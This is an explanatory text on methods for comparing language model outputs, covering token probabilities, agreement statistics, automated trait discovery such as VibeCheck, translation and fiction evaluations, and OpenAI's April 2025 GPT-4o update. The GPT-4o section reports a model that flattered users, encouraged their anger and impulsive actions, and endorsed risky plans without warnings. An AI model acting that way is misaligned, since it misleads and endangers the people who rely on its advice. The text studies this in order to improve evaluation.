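Models divide words into tokens differently, which makes average token probabilities hard to compare. Suppose one model writes "presumptuous" as a single token with a probability of 50%. Another splits it into three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 99% and 99%. The second model's average is 83%, so it looks much more confident, even though it gave the whole word a probability of 49%. Multiplying the probabilities within each word, or adding their logarithms, makes the comparison fairer.

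When a reader turns on the probability view in LLMbench, the tool sends the prompt again and gets a new response with its probabilities. Unless the two responses are identical, the probabilities don't apply to the text the reader started with. In a separate Gemini run of the Calvino prompt, the token at position 26 was "intersects", with a probability of only 1.63%. Readers should therefore turn on the view before they start taking notes, and save the response together with its probabilities.

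The probabilities can also change between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, and the log-probabilities of its first output token fluctuated around their averages. Gemini's probabilities for "the" (15.11%) and "through" (13.91%) are close enough that another request might have reversed their order.

Averaging many requests reveals small changes in a model. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 model services this way every hour for more than four months, at an estimated cost of 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices. They found 37 suspected changes. None of the companies they contacted confirmed one, but two replied that they couldn't share details. The method can't distinguish a new version of a model from new hardware. It also doesn't show how the responses changed, so someone who finds a change still has to compare responses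 from before and after it.

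## Testing whether an observed difference holds across many responses

After reading responses D and E about the pay gap, someone might note that "D reassures where E explains." This may suggest that the model behind D usually reassures people more, but one pair of responses can't show that. To find out, the reader needs new pairs of responses and a way to score them.

### From a note to a score

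Suppose model X wrote D and model Y wrote E. The reader starts by turning the note into a trait axis, a named dimension with a description of each end. "Explains" and "reassures" are a poor choice for the two ends, because a response can do both or neither. Two separate axes work better, and the one for reassurance could be:

On an invented scale for reassurance, a response rated low makes no promise about how things will go, and a response rated high tells the person that things will go well or that there is nothing to fear.

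Next, both models respond to 100 new requests for advice. These don't include the pay prompt, because the pair of responses that suggested the note would be certain to support it. Two readers separately mark which response in each pair is more reassuring, with the models' names hidden and the order random. Someone then converts their marks to scores: 1 for X's response, -1 for Y's, and 0 if the two are about equal or the axis doesn't apply.

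| Invented results | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both readers chose X's response | 34 |
| Both chose Y's response | 14 |
| Both scored 0 | 26 |
| One chose X's, the other scored 0 | 12 |
| One chose Y's, the other scored 0 | 8 |
| One chose X's, the other chose Y's | 6 |

The readers agree on 74 pairs, but some of that could be luck. If each reader chose X's response 43% of the time, chose Y's 21% of the time and scored 0 otherwise, random scoring at those rates would produce agreement on 35.9% of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

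kappa = (0.74 − 0.359) / (1 − 0.359) = 0.59

Kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If kappa is close to 0, the description of the axis probably needs rewriting before the scores mean anything.

To combine the two readers' scores, a pair goes to X or Y if at least one reader chose that model's response and the other didn't choose the opposite one. This gives 46 pairs at 1, 22 at -1 and 32 at 0. The average is called the separability score:

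separability = (sum of scores) / (number of pairs) = (46 − 22) / 100 = 0.24

The 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.39, so X's responses are probably more reassuring than Y's on prompts like these. But the difference is modest. Someone who tried to identify X's response by picking the more reassuring one, and guessed at random on ties, would be right 62% of the time.

The three counts are worth reporting along with the average. An average of 0.24 could also come from 24 pairs at 1, 76 at 0 and none at -1, which would mean that Y never reassured more than X.

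### How VibeCheck automates the test

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes software that uses language models for this whole job, including finding the axes, or "vibes". GPT-4o reads two models' responses to a small random set of prompts, usually 20, in batches of five. For each batch, it lists axes on which the responses differ and describes the low and high end of each. Many of these overlap, so the software groups similar axes and GPT-4o merges them, leaving about ten to test.

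Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, then score a larger set of pairs on every axis. Each judge receives each pair in both orders, and its score is 0 if its choice changes with the order. The software combines the two judges' scores using the same rule as in the invented example.

The software drops an axis if the judges' kappa is below 0.2 or if its separability is between -0.05 and 0.05. The remaining axes go into a statistical model that predicts which language model wrote which response. GPT-4o then proposes new axes based on the pairs the statistical model got wrong. The process usually runs for three rounds, and Dunlap and colleagues found little improvement after three to five.

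Both cut-offs are lenient. The two readers in the invented example would have reached a kappa of 0.2 by agreeing on only 49 of the 100 pairs. For science and coding prompts, VibeCheck had 346 pairs for choosing axes. If the judges saw a difference in two-thirds of those pairs, an axis on which the models were equal would still pass the separability cut-off about a quarter of the time. So it matters that the researchers measured their final results on pairs they had held back.

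### Plain differences that explain few votes

VibeCheck's main test used 2024 Arena votes comparing Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was about as popular as the other two, although they did better on standard benchmarks. VibeCheck found that Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics. Llama also used "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often.

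With ten such axes, the software could tell which response was Llama's 80% of the time, but it was much worse at predicting votes. The paper's summary gives an accuracy of 61% for votes, but its detailed results give 59.3% for these axes and 61.1% for ten generic ones, such as formality and conciseness, that GPT-4o had listed without seeing any responses. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026), a dissertation that includes this work, has the same results. With 839 test pairs, a gap of less than two points could easily be chance. Finding axes in the actual responses made the models easier to tell apart (80.3% instead of 72.1%) but didn't help predict what people preferred.

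The last column below, calculated from the models' win rates, shows how often someone would be right by always picking the more popular side.

| Dunlap and colleagues' comparisons | Telling the models apart | Predicting preferences | Always picking the more popular side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, all prompts | 80.3% | 59.3% | 50% |
| The same models, science and coding | 68.7% | 57.3% | 56% |
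| The same models, writing and chat | 77.2% | 62.0% | 57% |
| Command X and TNLG v2, news summaries | 71.3% | 61.4% | 71% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 405B, math | 97.1% | 72.8% | 76% |
| GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash, image captions | 99.1% | 89.0% | 80% |

Llama won half of its Arena battles overall, so recognizing its response did not help predict the vote. A trait can distinguish nearly everything a model writes even when voters are evenly split on whether they like it. Voters' preference for a trait can also depend on the type of prompt. Humor and emotional language were associated with winning on writing prompts and losing on science and coding prompts, so their effects partly cancel out in the overall figure.

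The gap is clearest in math. Llama 405B put its steps under headings and explained them at length, so the software almost always recognized it, but the axes predicted preferences no better than always picking GPT-4o would have. They beat that simple rule by about 9 points for captions and for all Arena prompts together, and by at most 5 points in the other rows. The preferences in the last three rows came from two model judges instead of people. One judge was GPT-4o, which therefore judged its own math solutions.

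Conversely, two models can be hard to tell apart by style and still easy to choose between. Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, collected about 3 million texts from 12 older models and trained software to identify the writer of each. Most of its mistakes were between similar models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Yet Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between related models were more one-sided than the models' scores predicted.

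### What VibeCheck missed

To check VibeCheck against human readers, Dunlap and colleagues used an earlier study in which 200 annotators compared people's answers with those of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. VibeCheck's axes matched eight of the ten points drawn from the annotators' observations, though some matches are loose. For instance, the researchers paired "GPT includes disclaimers about advice limitations" with the annotators' point that ChatGPT refuses questions beyond its knowledge, but adding a disclaimer is different from refusing to answer.

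VibeCheck missed that ChatGPT keeps strictly to the question while people drift to other subjects, and that ChatGPT may fabricate facts. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these omissions to weaknesses in GPT-4o, which proposed the axes. A stronger model might do better, but an invented fact can look just like a true one, so even a good reader may need to check it against another source.

An accuracy axis doesn't solve the problem if the judge can't tell which response is correct. One prompt asked which way the parabola x = ay² opens when a is negative. Llama answered "down" and GPT-4 answered "to the left", which is correct, but GPT-4o-mini rated Llama higher for technical accuracy. Two judges can make the same mistake, so a high kappa shows that they can recognize a trait, but not that they score it correctly.

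Agreement was moderate overall, with an average kappa of 0.46 for the Llama comparison. That is reasonable for judgments about text, since Song and colleagues' professional translators reached about half that on a similar measure when choosing the better of two translations. In a check of Arena votes on prompts with images, Dunlap reports that experts agreed with one another 77% of the time, excluding ties. If chance agreement would be 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.54.

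The judges agreed least, with a kappa of 0.32, about which response used more personal pronouns, even though a short program can count pronouns exactly. For traits like this, a judge only adds errors. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) likewise uses software to measure the length, range of vocabulary and frequency of disclaimers in responses from 2024 and 2026 models.

### Later ways of finding differences automatically

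A separability score, like a win rate, can hide differences that cancel out, for example if X reassures more about work and Y more about health. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, 2025) addresses this problem for image models with a method called CompCon. CompCon searches for a feature that appears in one model's images but not the other's, and for the kind of prompt that produces it. It proposes a description of those prompts, generates new prompts that fit, checks whether the difference appears, and revises the description.

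CompCon found that the image model PixArt tends to add wet streets when a prompt mentions loneliness. The researchers compared it with simpler methods on 60 differences they had constructed themselves, so they knew the right answers. The same approach could work for text, but this test covered only images.

Other methods use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break down a language model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature might respond to slang or to questions that ask for clarification. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), also a chapter of the dissertation, describes a method in which Llama 3.3 70B reads every response and software records which features become active. The software then compares how often each feature occurs in different models' responses. Another model labels the features beforehand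 by looking at phrases that do and don't activate them.

The researchers tested this method on texts with known differences, such as film genres and responses written in different tones. GPT-5 rated, from 0 to 1, how well the top five features matched the true difference. The ratings averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. The method did less well on some tones. For "imaginative", one of the top features was about groups gathering to share stories, and GPT-5 rated it 0.

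The method was then used to compare xAI's Grok 4 with other leading models of 2025 on 1,000 Arena prompts. According to a model judge, Grok 4 more often cleared up ambiguities (by 20 percentage points) and invited the user to continue the conversation (by 46 points). One prompt described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left "the basket". Grok 4 pointed out that the prompt had not mentioned a basket and worked through what the user might have meant.

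This approach covers every response, whereas VibeCheck usually looks for axes in 20 prompts at a time. It also used between an eighth and a half as many tokens as methods that relied on language models alone. But it can only find differences that its features describe. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features had no description, possibly because the company that made the feature set had removed many features related to harmful content. The approach might therefore miss a difference in harmful content.

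*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to explain votes. The autoencoder learns 32 features of the difference between two responses, with about four active in a typical pair. GPT-5 describes each feature from five examples, and another model checks the description on up to 300 more pairs. The researchers then estimate how each feature affects a response's chance of winning, after adjusting for length. In Arena's data, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, and headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19.

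Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its voters express. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, no number of votes will show whether people like formality. Even when responses do differ, the difference may have little effect on votes. In the Community Alignment dataset, 12% of pairs differed in whether the answer depended on the user's circumstances, but this changed the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

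They validated the features in three ways:

- The features captured 67% of a reward model's advantage over guessing. (A reward model is trained to predict which response people prefer, but doesn't explain why.)
- In 5,000 pairs where annotators had explained their choice, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60.4% of the time. Four random inactive features matched 33.3% of the time.
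- Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 features helpful and found all 47 understandable.

The comparison with inactive features shows how easily a broad description can match an explanation by luck. The researchers also left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, partly because their numerical summaries of text probably don't capture whether an answer is right. So this method, like VibeCheck, is much better suited to finding differences in style and values than to detecting false statements.

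*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) condenses a set of votes into a short list of written principles, which can reveal the voters' biases. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for contexts in which one model gives certain words or punctuation a higher probability than another does, such as "were" in "if you were" or an exclamation mark after an emotional statement. The results could help someone reading token probabilities decide where to look.

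### Standards that change during the reading

All these tests need a standard for what counts as reassuring, and people may not know their standard until they have read some responses. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine people who used language models professionally try EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks. In EvalGen, a model suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each one while the user marks responses as good or bad. The tool then keeps the checks that best match the user's marks.

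Marking the responses helped users work out the criteria they needed for marking. Even those who started by marking refined their criteria as they continued, and some went back and changed earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues concluded that people can't fully settle their criteria before judging some output. The study had only nine participants and used a task the researchers supplied, so it can't show how common this is.

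Criteria drift can change a result. Suppose that, halfway through the reassurance test, a reader decides that "It's completely understandable to feel hurt" is sympathy, because it makes no promise about how things will go. Going back, both readers find that 15 of the 46 pairs they gave to X contain only sympathy of this kind, and they change those scores to 0:

separability = (31 − 22) / 100 = 0.09

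The interval now runs from about -0.05 to 0.23, so the test no longer shows that X reassures more. X may still be more sympathetic, but testing that would require a separate axis. If the readers had kept their first standard, they would have reported a clear difference in reassurance that was partly a difference in sympathy.

Changing the standard is risky too, since a reader who wants X to come out ahead can keep adjusting it until X does. A sensible compromise is to score a first batch of perhaps 30 pairs, revising the standard as often as necessary, then leave it unchanged while scoring a new batch, and count only the new batch toward the result.

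*When Rubrics Backfire* reports that natural-looking edits to a model judge's written instructions can pass the usual checks and still cut the judge's accuracy by up to 27.9% on the material it is meant for. After any change to the instructions, the developer should again compare the judge's verdicts with people's on the prompts that matter.

### What a count leaves out

Some of what a close reader notices can't be placed on an axis. People interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how users compare many responses, often talked about how varied a model's responses were but had no shared way to measure that variety. One participant had asked for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy was always called Joe and the dog Fido, and the participant wondered whether that made the stories similar.

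Counting also easily loses context. "You have nothing to lose by asking" is a fault in D because asking for a raise can go wrong, but the same words would be reasonable to someone wondering whether to ask a librarian for help. Both responses would get a 1 for reassurance, so the total can't show whether the model reassures people when it should.

Irony causes a different problem because readers can disagree about whether a phrase is ironic. For example, a user might say they plan to quit by insulting their boss, and the response might begin "Sure, what could possibly go wrong?" One reader may take this literally, while another may read it as a warning. Such disagreements lower kappa, and if there are enough of them, VibeCheck drops the axis. Dropping it makes sense for measurement, but a phrase that careful readers understand in opposite ways may be the most important part of the response.

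Serious faults that occur only once are the most likely to be missed. If one response in 100 recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller, an axis for dangerous advice has a separability of only 0.01, well below VibeCheck's cut-off. The software would probably never propose that axis, because a set of 20 prompts has only about an 18% chance of including such a response. The participants in *Beyond One Output* considered these rare cases disproportionately important for reliability and safety. Someone who finds one should report it separately, with the prompt and the exact words of the response.

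## Deciding when the votes and the readers disagree

Voters can favor a model that careful readers have doubts about. OpenAI had to decide which group to trust in April 2025, before updating GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that each update went through before launch.

| Check | What it measured |
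|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of prompts for math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who spent a lot of time talking with it |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether malicious users could get harmful help, but also answers on subjects such as suicide |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns from a small number of users |

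The offline scores generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these remarks, but launched it because users had responded well. The rollout started on April 24 and finished the next day.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. It also encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes its response to a business idea involving excrement: "you're not selling poop. You're selling a feeling". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

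OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. This weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will probably get more of them in a test, whether or not its advice is good. Meta's experimental Maverick had done well on Arena earlier that month for a similar reason.

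OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over qualitative warnings, even when A/B tests look good.

### How much the warning was worth

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the expert testers explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* emphasizes the lack of a sycophancy test and treats it as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early. Such a test might have caught the problem without the experts.

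The testers' unease was a good reason to investigate before launching, for example by reading conversations from the A/B test. But more reading might not have found the fault, since the testers had already spent a lot of time with the model.

One bad launch also can't show how often such warnings are right. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) writes that models often seem strange in testing and that it can be very hard to work out why. If testers felt uneasy about 10 of 20 updates and only two of those 10 had serious faults, a company that blocked all 10 would lose eight good updates. People outside OpenAI don't know how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

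OpenAI has since measured sycophancy directly. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page that tracks test results, lists a fall of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users for a GPT-5 model. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report, described a growing effort at OpenAI to make ChatGPT disagree with users when it should. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find the flattery as bad as ever. The reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise, but five tests are too few to settle the question.

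OpenAI has also become more careful about what a clean test result means. In September 2026, it added a caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Its promise to let qualitative warnings block a launch is harder to check, because the public rarely hears about canceled launches.

### Quick and careful judgments of translations

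Translation is a good subject for comparing quick and careful judgments because someone who knows both languages can check a translation against the original. The annual WMT conference has people rate competing translation systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in news translations from the 2020 round, ten from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, including some by human translators. Other professionals and crowd workers rated the same translations from 0 to 6.

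Ten translations make 45 pairs. The table, calculated from the published rankings, shows how many of these pairs each group put in the same order as the translators who marked errors.

| Same order as error marking | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, 0–6 ratings | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 ratings | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Original WMT ratings | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

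Professionals who only gave a rating produced almost the same ranking as those who marked every error, so expertise seems to have mattered more than the method. On German, crowd workers agreed with the professionals on the top two and bottom three. On Chinese, the original ratings came from crowd workers who compared each translation with a human one instead of with the Chinese text. Those ratings matched the professionals' order only as often as a coin toss would.

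Some of the gap is probably noise, since each segment got three ratings from professionals but at most about one from the other groups. But the groups seem to differ more systematically on a German translation that linguists had reworded as much as they could to make it less literal. The original raters ranked it last of ten and crowd workers ranked it fifth, while both groups of professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate.

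WMT has since relied more on experts. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), non-experts gave most of WMT's direct scores from 2015 to 2023, but in the method WMT introduced in 2024, experts mark errors and then give a score out of 100.

Experts can still work too quickly. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 professional translators to judge eight of the 2024 English-to-Russian translations again without time pressure. They took a median of 6.31 minutes per segment, compared with 34 seconds in the original evaluation, and marked 4.66 errors instead of 0.65. Another group, whose members didn't need translation experience, used WMT's method, took 2.46 minutes and marked 3.34 errors, so the extra time probably accounts for much of the difference.

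The same three systems came last, in the same order, in all three sets of overall scores. The rankings differed more at the top. The original error marks favored the human translation, but the 13 translators' marks put two machine translations ahead of it. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best machines may now be more accurate than people but less fluent. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, which made one of the systems. That system came fifth in the translators' overall scores, as it had in the original scores, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism.

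Careful judgments may be getting faster and cheaper. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found that professional translators worked faster when they saw three translations at once instead of one (53.7 seconds per segment instead of 77.8) and agreed with each other slightly more. However, they also marked fewer errors (1.5 per segment instead of 1.9), so they may have read less thoroughly. WMT (2026) planned to use side-by-side evaluation this year. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes software that finds translation errors about as well as experts at roughly a twentieth of the cost.

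### Trained writers and general readers

Taste plays a larger part in judging fiction. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US creative writing programs. The writers and three AI models wrote short excerpts in the styles of 50 well-known authors. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

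In one part of the study, the models got only instructions and sample passages. In another, the researchers trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 of the authors.

The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. If p is the share of choices that went to AI, the ratio is:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

General readers' ratio of 5.42 for the specially trained model therefore means they chose its writing about 70% of the time. The table converts the writing-quality ratios to percentages.

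| Chakrabarty and colleagues' results | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose AI, models with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Chose AI, model trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement (kappa), instructions only | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement (kappa), trained on the author's books | 0.67 | 0.12 |

When the AI had only instructions, the two groups preferred opposite sides. After it received the extra training, both preferred the AI. General readers barely agreed with one another about particular excerpts, so one reader's vote does little to predict another's, even though the average over thousands of votes is fairly precise.

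*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyzes the reasons people gave, using the same writers and excerpts but only 131 general readers. General readers often praised writing that "flows well" or is easy to follow. Trained writers more often quoted particular lines and discussed the narrator's perspective or the imagery. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences.

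This paper reports that trained writers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs with the instructed models, but that figure is based on the majority vote of three judges. If each judge independently picks the human excerpt 73.5% of the time, the majority will pick it about 83% of the time.

The writers' preference may partly reflect a dislike of AI mannerisms. They were less likely to choose an excerpt if detection software rated it as more likely to be AI-generated, a pattern that was much weaker among general readers. The software caught 97% of AI excerpts before the extra training and 3% after it. If regular users tire of the same mannerisms, the writers' reactions could predict how those users will feel later.

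Other studies have found a similar split. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists several in which average readers rated AI writing above human writing and literary experts rated it below. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages.

### The case for each side

Votes come from many people with real prompts, so no one person's taste decides the result. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew its GPT‑4o update, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality can't suit them all. A few expert testers are unlikely to represent them all either. Lambert points out that many people at leading labs use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model, so they may miss problems that ordinary users have. Lambert also asks whether the withdrawn update might have been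 much better for most conversations and bad only for personal reflection and debate, which OpenAI's published account doesn't rule out.

However, voters usually judge a response before they know what will come of it. Someone may enjoy praise for their business plan and lose their savings a year later, and their family, who never voted, may share the loss. OpenAI first explained the update by saying that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Voters also often can't check a response's facts, because people tend to ask about things they don't know.

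Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. A judge who didn't write the prompt has less reason to enjoy the flattery, but may not understand what the writer wanted.

Votes should usually decide disputes about how pleasant or readable a response is. Votes deserve less weight when readers have found a false statement, a missing warning or advice that could do harm later, because the voters probably didn't know about the problem. Readers can't observe later harm either, so they need to test what they suspect.

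### A procedure for resolving the conflict

A developer in this position can take four steps:

1. Read a random sample of the new version's wins and losses, with the results and the models' names hidden.
2. Describe the suspected fault precisely enough for someone else to recognize it.
3. Count how often it occurs in new pairs of responses.
4. Compare the cost of a bad launch with the cost of a needless delay.

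The sample should include losses because a habit that appears equally often in wins and losses probably isn't what voters like. If a fault affects 5% of responses, a sample of forty has an 87% chance of including at least one example. A developer worried about rare but serious conversations, such as those about health, should also read some of those separately.

Testers who can't explain what bothers them about a new version can chat with both versions without knowing which is which. A tester who identifies the new version in 16 of 20 chats has almost certainly noticed a difference, since guessing would do that well only about 0.6% of the time. If testers can't tell the versions apart, their unease may have come from knowing which one was new.

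### An invented launch decision

Suppose a company tests a new version of an advice assistant. The new version wins 2,200 of 4,000 votes against the old version, with no ties, for a win rate of 55% and a 95% interval of about 53.5% to 56.5%. Several testers say it seems "too nice".

The team reads 40 of the new version's wins and 40 of its losses. In 10 of the wins but only 3 of the losses, the new version endorses a risky plan without mentioning the risk. Voters may like these endorsements, although the difference could be chance.

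"Too nice" is too vague to count, so the team defines the fault as "endorses the user's plan and leaves out a serious risk that is clear from the prompt". It then collects 300 new prompts about risky plans and has two readers mark both versions' responses. The fault occurs in 66 of the new version's responses (22%) and 24 of the old version's (8%), a difference of 14 percentage points (interval roughly 8 to 20). The team also tries 100 sensible plans, because a model that objected to everything would pass the first test. Both versions rarely raise needless objections.

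The testers were right about the fault, but the team still has to decide how much it matters. Suppose the assistant has a million conversations a day, 2% of them about risky plans, and one missing warning in 50 leads to a serious loss:

extra missing warnings per day = 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.14 = 2,800

extra serious losses per day = 2,800 / 50 = 56

In return, the new version gives the preferred response in 55% of conversations instead of 45%, a net gain of 100,000 conversations a day. Launching makes sense only if preventing one serious loss is worth less than about 1,800 slightly better conversations (100,000 / 56). If the losses include people's savings or health, the team should delay. The true benefit may also be smaller, since users normally see only one response.

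The one-in-50 figure is the weakest part of this calculation. If only one missing warning in 5,000 leads to a serious loss, the launch would cause about one such loss every two days, and each would have to outweigh nearly 180,000 better conversations to justify not launching. The team could then reasonably launch. It should therefore try to estimate the real rate, for example by asking users a few weeks later what they did with the advice.

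Suppose the team delays for two weeks and trains the model to mention serious risks. The revised version wins 53% of 4,000 new votes. It fails to mention serious risks in 9% of its responses to 300 new risky prompts, about the same rate as the old version. The company can now launch it, even though it is less popular than the version the testers objected to.
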